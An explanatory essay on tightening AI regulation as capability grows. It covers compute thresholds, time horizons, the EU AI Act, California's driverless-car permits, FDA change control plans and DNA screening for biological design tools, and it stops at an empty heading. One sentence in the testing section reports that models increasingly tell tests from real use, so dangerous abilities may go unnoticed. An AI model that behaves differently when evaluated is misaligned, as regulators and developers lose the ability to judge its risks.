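# Tightening AI regulation as capability grows: which rules, and when

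## What does it mean to tighten AI rules as capability grows?

Tightening AI rules as capability grows means making the legal duties of people who build, sell or use AI depend on what their systems can do. The developer of a weak system would have few duties, perhaps none beyond ordinary consumer law, while the developer of a system that could break into a bank's network would have many. At some level of capability, the law might forbid the work. Similarly, shops in most countries can sell vitamins with little paperwork, but the maker of a new heart drug has to run clinical trials before selling it.

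Grading the rules this way is appealing largely because of a problem that the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A rule that starts light and becomes stricter after a measurable change looks like a way to limit both risks, but whether it does depends on what the law can measure and how fast anyone can respond.

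### The stages of capability

A narrow system does one kind of task. For example, the software that drives a Waymo robotaxi can steer a car through traffic but cannot draft a letter or read an X-ray.

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, researching a question on the web, analysing scientific data, building a website and testing software among the tasks the model can do. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list changes with every major release.

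Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though each bill or treaty draft words this differently, and no such system exists. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, use the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. One form they consider is a very large collective of AI agents working together. They add that even such a system would not be omnipotent.

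One stage between general-purpose models and superintelligence, when general models do much of the work of AI research, matters a good deal for the law. A model at this stage may still be worse than people at many things, but its successors arrive faster. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up research, and the research yields faster, more capable and more numerous AI that speeds up research further. In ordinary exponential growth, capability C rises at a constant proportional rate, dC/dt = kC. If capability also raises that rate, as in dC/dt = kC², the growth is hyperbolic and the formula runs to infinity at a finite date, which nothing in nature does. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before then, but nobody knows where the frictions set in for AI research.

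This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term with a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, which is used from here on, AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on its own laboratory, uses the weak sense, which covers any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in the weak sense but, as far as the published evidence shows, not in the strong one. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

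The evidence from Anthropic is more striking and harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a lot of this on trust. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists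 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

These stages overlap. Robotaxis will still need rules when general models do research, and one company may well run narrow systems, frontier models and automated research at the same time. Models also improve unevenly. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", since leading systems answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. A single model could therefore belong to the research stage in one field and be fairly primitive in another.

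Generality is also a poor guide to danger. A program that only proposes poisonous molecules or picks targets for a weapon could do far more damage than a small chatbot that can discuss anything. Sexton also notes that everyday harms such as scams, deepfakes and discriminatory decisions often involve systems nowhere near the frontier. A law that became stricter only as systems became more general would miss both kinds of harm.

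### From disclosure to prohibition

Rules can tighten by applying the same duty to more systems or by making the duty stricter. The table lists the main kinds of duty from least to most strict.

| Rule | What it involves | Who decides whether the system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes facts about the system, such as its training data and known risks | The developer |
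| Incident reporting | The developer tells an authority when something goes wrong | The developer |
| Testing | The developer checks for named dangers, usually before release | The developer |
| Independent audit | An outside examiner checks the developer's tests and claims | The developer, with an outsider's findings on record |
| Prior approval | The developer applies for permission and waits for an answer | The authority, beforehand |
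| Power to halt | The authority can order the developer to stop training, withdraw a model or switch it off | The authority, at any time |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build the system, or nobody may use it in a given way | The legislature |

Lighter kinds of law already exist. According to Sexton, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their training data and other documentation, and laws in California and New York call for incident reports and for transparency reports that include risk assessments. These rules stop nothing by themselves, so their value depends on how regulators, customers and journalists use the information. They also depend on the developer having accurate information about its own model.

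Testing is supposed to show what a model can do, but it has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. An audit provides another check, but its value depends heavily on its terms. METR's review of Anthropic was voluntary, and the company kept the right to redact non-public information. A statute could give auditors stronger rights, or require a fuller version of the audit report that only the regulator sees.

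The largest jump on the scale is from audit to prior approval, because from there on the developer no longer makes the final decision. One could reasonably swap the rows for approval and the power to halt. If the authority does nothing, a developer who needs approval cannot proceed, while one who only faces a possible halt can. A halting power that the authority never uses burdens most developers very little, whereas an approval regime delays all of them, including the many whose systems would have done no harm.

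A rule's breadth matters as much as its strictness. The Take It Down Act, a US law, makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. A prohibition is the strictest kind of rule, but this one requires almost nothing of most AI developers. A disclosure duty on every company that trains a model of any size would be far lighter for each company, but might well cost more in total.

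### Uses, models and companies

The Take It Down Act is a rule on a use, meaning it targets what a person does, regardless of the tool. Rules of this kind address the harm directly without restricting the technology. They work best where lawmakers can name the harmful act in advance, which is fairly easy for a narrow system and much harder for a model with thousands of uses. They also do little about harm that arises before anyone outside the company has used the model, for instance if thieves copy it or if it misbehaves during internal deployment (the developer's own use of it).

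Rules on models put the duty on the developer, who tests or documents a model once, to the benefit of every product that contains it. But a model is only part of what people run. Sexton gives the examples of OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, software platforms that let a model operate a computer. These platforms bring risks of their own, which a rule confined to the model would not cover.

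A rule on companies applies to the developer as an organisation. It can require secure premises, protection for staff who report dangers, or a named executive who is accountable for safety, and it can cover everything the firm does internally, including work on models it never releases. But it may miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it applies in full to a large company whose models are harmless.

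All of these rules apply before harm occurs, whereas liability applies afterwards, when an injured person sues and a court orders whoever was at fault to pay. This gives companies a reason to be careful without the state having to know in advance which precautions are needed, which is an advantage when the technology is changing this fast. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Victims may also be unable to show which model caused the harm. And for harm on the scale that most worries people about advanced AI, a court award would come too late to help much. Liability seems better suited to frequent, limited harms than to rare, enormous ones, and a legal system can combine it with rules that apply beforehand.

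### Triggers and the units behind them

A graded law needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings the stricter rule into effect. The trigger might be the amount of computation that went into a model, a capability the model shows in a test, or a property of the company such as its revenue or research spending. The trigger is separate from what the rule governs. For example, a legislature could impose security duties on a whole company because one of its models had passed a certain size.

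Lawmakers who base AI rules on computation measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Existing laws set thresholds for training computation at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the lower figure, so developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips together. FLOP measure the amount of computation used in training, not the model's ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

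A time horizon is an attempt to measure ability more directly, in units that a non-specialist can picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives fixing a simple bug as an example of a task that takes a few minutes,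 and building a complete software library as one that takes eight hours or more.

The measure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. It doesn't mean that the AI can do anything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are tidy, with clear success criteria, and the human times are those of a competent newcomer rather than someone who already knows the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone writing a time horizon into law would have to account for this.

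### Capabilities in autumn 2026

By November 2026 the best models could complete checkable tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, but they still fell short where the work called for judgement. METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report by The Information, gives the working-week figure for recent models including GPT-6 Astra and says that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is uncertain. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks; the November set contains longer tasks, but most of the human times in it are estimates. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its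 staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Naam, using the companies' internal data, estimates that the real tasks models can complete with 80% success take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after his own upward adjustment. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, since they require a higher success rate on messier work, but they suggest that test results overstate what the models can do. Hacking is the clearest exception. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no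 model of 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, without the safeguards of the public version, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

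## Which rules do narrow systems need?

Most narrow systems need rules on their use, since lawmakers can usually name the likely harm in advance. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may discriminate, and one that drives a car may hit someone. Such rules work fairly well for driverless cars and medical devices. The EU has the broadest law of this kind, but its main duties have not taken effect yet. Rules on use do not work for some biological software, because by the time anyone noticed the harmful use, it might be too late to stop it.

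### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their purpose and bans a few uses. Since February 2025, for example, it has banned using AI to build face-recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet. It has also banned using AI to read the emotions of employees and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

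A much longer list covers high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties. Some involve stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Others involve safety components of products, such as medical devices, that safety law already covers.

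Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the high-risk rules it would have to work out how the software could harm applicants, for instance by marking down women who took a career break, and reduce that risk before selling it. Its training data would have to be relevant and reasonably representative. The software would have to keep logs, come with instructions that explain its limits to employers, and let a person override its rankings. The company would also have to document all this, check the product against the law's requirements, enter it in an EU database and report serious incidents after it goes on sale. For most stand-alone systems the company does the check itself and needs no one's permission to sell, though biometric systems such as face recognition can need an outside examiner.

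These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers kept most of the duties and attributed the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and delays in setting up the national authorities that would oversee the rules. The Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so without standards, companies would have had to comply without knowing what to measure or what counts as passing. But the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without these protections for another 16 months, and the standards could be late again.

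The grace period for existing products could be a bigger weakness. If a company puts the first copy of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Two rival hiring programs could face different rules because one went on sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also rewards them for launching early and avoiding significant design changes, even those that would make the product fairer. For systems meant for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

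Sorting systems by purpose is also harder when the underlying model has no single purpose. A company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then share documentation and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave the hiring tool's provider responsible for software it has no right to examine. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, but they do not fill this gap.

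Two new EU bans apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The US Take It Down Act targets people who distribute intimate images, whereas the EU bans also reach companies that supply the software. A supplier breaks the law if it built the system to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable, reproducible and obtainable without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material.

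The bans therefore reach general image generators as well as "nudify" apps. The European Union counts suppliers' safeguards as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the duty becomes stricter as filters improve, without anyone amending the law. This creates some uncertainty for suppliers, particularly those that release models openly and cannot fix copies already on other people's computers. The regulation's rules on corrections take a supplier's release strategy into account, but it may take a few court cases to establish what that means.

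### Driverless cars in California

California is a better example of rules that tighten or relax in response to evidence. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages, each tied to an "operational design domain". This is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work, including roads, speeds and weather. The table shows the stages for vehicles that need no driver.

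| Permit | What the company may do | Evidence it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Run vehicles on public roads with a trained test driver at the wheel, without charging passengers | Trials under controlled conditions and a safety case |
| Testing without a driver | Run vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, still without charging passengers | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, or 500,000 for heavy trucks |
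| Deployment | Operate outside the testing programme, including commercially | A further 50,000 miles without a driver, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is safe enough to operate. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must cover the software, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations, and officials may ask outside experts to review it. The company also submits records of collisions, hard braking and vehicles that got stuck. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. A robotaxi company needs separate permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers.

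The required mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. A company with no serious crash in 50,000 miles has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, only that its cars have fewer than about one per 17,000 miles. Traffic deaths in the US run at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so it would take about 250 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car does no worse. The test miles can expose a plainly incompetent car, but most of the evidence about safety has to come after deployment, so the DMV's power to act on that later evidence matters at least as much as the entry test.

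The DMV used this power in 2023 against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed that account.

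The suspension came 22 days after the crash, which is quick for a regulator. It was also proportionate, because Cruise could still test with a driver and its rival Waymo could keep operating as before. But the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. A regulator that acts on evidence can be misled by whoever supplies it, and the firm under investigation usually has the most evidence. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

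California's current rules for autonomous vehicles date from April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), officials can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather its cars may drive in, without suspending its permit. If they do suspend it, the company has to explain how it has fixed the problem before its cars can return. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

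The same rules opened California's driverless programme to heavy trucks, which the state had previously excluded. Mishra (2026) reports for Reuters that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have prevented heavy driverless trucks from operating, and that the DMV then worked on a way to lift its restriction. Trucks must now complete 500,000 test miles at each stage, ten times the requirement for a car. Up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the company supplies the same reports that California requires.

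The permit rules still have a gap for new driving software. A company needs fresh approval, and usually another 25,000 test miles, to operate in a new area, on a new type of road or at a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. It must keep its driving software up to date, but it can replace that software without a new permit, even though much of the car's safety depends on it. Requiring approval for every update would be a bad solution because it would also delay safety fixes.

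### Medical devices that change after approval

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally has to make another submission. This works better for a hip implant than for software that could improve each time its makers retrain it on more scans. The FDA has found a way to deal with such updates.

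A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, it has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their likely effects. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The maker might promise to release the new version only if it still catches at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company can then release a retrained version that catches 96% without a new application, but has to keep the old version if the new one catches only 94%. The plan would not cover a version that also looks for tumours.

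The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's current guidance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised it, stress that the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as the plan describes. The FDA doesn't review each update again, but it decides beforehand which test results would justify an update. This approach depends on the quality of the plan's tests. If the 95% comes from one hospital's patients, the updated program might pass every time and still do badly elsewhere.

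The number of AI medical devices is growing quickly. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs, although the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's figure as 1,451. But most manufacturers do not use change control plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found this in a study of AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and called it a missed opportunity, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals. This may be partly because the FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024.

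The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. A stroke detector has one task and a fairly clear measure of success, so a plan can specify what counts as an improvement. Such a plan is much harder to write for a chatbot that answers any medical question. But people can still ask a general chatbot about their symptoms. The FDA's authority depends largely on the maker's intended use, so a company that sells its chatbot as a general assistant mostly stays outside it. Strict rules for narrow medical software could therefore push patients towards general software with fewer checks, though it is hard to say how often this happens.

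### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. They predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones, and researchers use them to look for medicines, vaccines and better industrial enzymes. These tools are very narrow, but the same knowledge might help a skilled person make a toxin or a virus more harmful. How much today's tools add to what a trained biologist can already do is uncertain, and turning a computer design into a working organism still takes much more work. The risk is still worrying because the harm could spread far beyond the people involved and kill a great many others.

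Rules on use do little to prevent the misuse of biological models. Developing biological weapons is already a serious crime in most countries, and prosecuting someone after an epidemic would do little for the victims. Someone could also misuse a downloaded model in private, where it would be harder to detect than a driverless car failing on a public street. Any useful rule has to apply earlier, to the model itself or to the materials needed to act on its output.

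Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on a model's training, security and safety tests once its training compute passed a threshold. The general threshold was 10^26 FLOP. It was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, because these are usually much smaller and the general threshold would have missed them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

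A well-funded university could afford to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. A hundred chips that can each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about a month at 40% of full speed. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, used far more. It has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per letter, gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

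But the amount of computation used to train a biological model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took far less than 10^23 FLOP. A small model trained on data about dangerous viruses might deserve more attention than a large one trained on data about crops. The lower threshold would have given the government useful information about who was training large biological models, but it was not a safeguard in itself.

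DNA screening controls access to physical materials. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies instead of making it themselves. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order matches, the company checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook, so lawmakers do not need to predict how good the models will become.

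Screening has weaknesses too. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that screening programs missed some AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. After a software fix, the programs caught most of them, so screening can keep up, but only with continued updates. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem. US policy issued in 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but privately funded buyers could still use companies that don't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025.

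Managing access would mean keeping most biological tools open while requiring developers of the riskiest to check who uses them or leave certain data out of training. Evo 2's developers left out data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. But Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The case against access rules is that biology depends heavily on shared software, and a slow or clumsy vetting system would mostly hinder honest researchers. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published it, and someone else may be able to retrain it on the missing data. Access rules therefore make most sense before release, for the few new tools where experts have found a specific reason for concern.

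### What to tighten now

Compulsory DNA screening is the narrow rule that most needs tightening. It should apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA or makes machines that produce it, regardless of who is paying. The main objection is cost, because false alarms take up expert time, which would be hardest on small companies. A shared screening service, partly funded by the state, could reduce much of that burden. Some buyers would still turn to suppliers abroad, so the rule would work better if several large markets adopted it. Even a partial rule would make dangerous DNA harder to obtain, though, and many suppliers already screen voluntarily. Access rules for the riskiest biological tools should come next, once there is an agreed way to identify those tools.

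For the other narrow systems, the authorities mostly need to use the powers they have. California and the FDA could each make a small addition to rules that already work reasonably well. California could require companies to notify the DMV of major software changes and attach test results, which would borrow the useful part of the FDA's approach without holding up safety fixes. The FDA could publish how devices perform after updates made under a change control plan. The EU should set a fixed end date for the grace period for private systems as well as public ones. Beyond that, it should not rewrite the high-risk duties yet, because doing so would probably delay them again, and nobody can tell whether they are too weak until there are standards, trained staff and a first round of enforcement.

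## How can a law tell which models need stricter rules?

A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a law cannot classify it by purpose, as the EU does with hiring software. The law has to use training compute, tested capability or the size of the company instead, and each of these misclassifies some models. Training compute is still the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look, mainly because developers can estimate it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs, and it misses a growing number of dangerous models as techniques improve.

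| Trigger | What it catches wrongly | What it misses | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models with harmless abilities | Small models that learned from large ones, and abilities that appear when a model runs for longer | Yes, roughly |
| Tested capability | Models that do well in a test but would do little harm in practice | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out | No |
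| The company's size or spending | Big spenders with harmless models | Small companies with dangerous models | Yes |

### How current laws define a frontier model

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million. According to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to use California's wording, and an Illinois law and a draft federal bill match it.

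The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than California's law and allows more exceptions. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results or the number of users. California's law does not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is.

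Small changes in wording can reverse a definition's effect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have brought in smaller models as they became more capable. After complaints from industry, legislators dropped the second test and required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million, so the final bill would have exempted large models once they became cheap enough to train.

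The figure of 10^26 has little scientific basis. President Biden's executive order set it before any model had reached it, to catch the next generation. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that point. Grok 3, from xAI, was the first model to pass it, in February 2025.

Researchers often prefer a definition that changes as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and includes agents built on top of a model. These definitions do not go out of date, but a company would have to know how its rivals' models perform to work out whether the law applied to it. That is a problem if the company faces a fine for getting the answer wrong.

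### Counting the computation

Training compute depends mainly on how many parameters a model has (N) and how many tokens it learns from (D). A token is a word or part of a word. When a model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore approximately:

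C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American states' threshold. These figures are close to those for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same number of parameters, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

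Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That put V3 well below both thresholds, but DeepSeek built R1 on it, which came close to OpenAI's best released model on mathematics and coding tests in early 2025.

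Lawmakers also have to decide which computation to count. Developers train a model in two phases: pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and post-training, when they refine its behaviour and skills. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training, because post-training usually added about 1% and many companies may refine the same model. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of the total, which weakens the case for leaving it out. The EU and California count both phases. It is still unclear whether to include a failed run that the developer restarted, or the computation another model used to write the training data, so two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

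Somebody also has to check whether a model falls under the stricter rules. Companies that rent out chips can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model itself, which makes an outside check possible. An outside check is harder when the developer owns its data centres. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. They cite an earlier New York City law on hiring software, under which few employers published the required audits.

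Even a perfect count of training compute would measure danger only indirectly. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. A lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation at each of these three steps were 0.8 and nothing else linked the four quantities. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, so three fairly good indicators would combine into a mediocre one. The step from ability to risk is probably the weakest, because the harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

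### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A capability that needs C FLOP today will need C / g^t after t years, and a tenth of C after ln 10 / ln g years. At g = 3, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At g = 6, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

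The value of g is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year is close to an earlier one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). That makes g about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold fall in the computation needed could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. A value of 6 is just above this range but still worth considering, because the study measured how well models predict text and mostly predates the newer training methods. The rate for a specific ability, such as hacking, could be quite different.

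Heim and Koessler put the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, so more and more models pass any fixed compute threshold. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant to pick out a handful of exceptional models could end up covering a large part of the industry, while missing small models with the abilities that first worried lawmakers.

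Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP meant to cover only the newest and least understood models would have to rise fourfold a year, reaching 6.4 × 10^27 after three years. One meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability would have to fall. At g = 3, it would be 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, about 1,700 times lower than the rising threshold, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

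There is a reasonable case for stricter rules on new models, because they are the most likely to have abilities that nobody expected. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a law could cover models until regulators understand them, much as the US treats a chemical as new until it joins an official list. But familiarity does not make a model safe. If a model could help a novice to make a virus more harmful, it could still do so two years later, when more capable models existed and far more people could afford something similar. Regulators could relax the rules only if defences such as DNA screening had improved.

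This disagreement is already affecting EU policy. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. A higher threshold would make sense for a rule about novelty, but a rule about danger would then exclude models at least as capable as those the EU was worried about in 2023.

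A similar line for supercomputers failed in the US. In the 1990s, export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, so the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and the Institute for Law & AI says the controls were ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

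### Capability without a large training run

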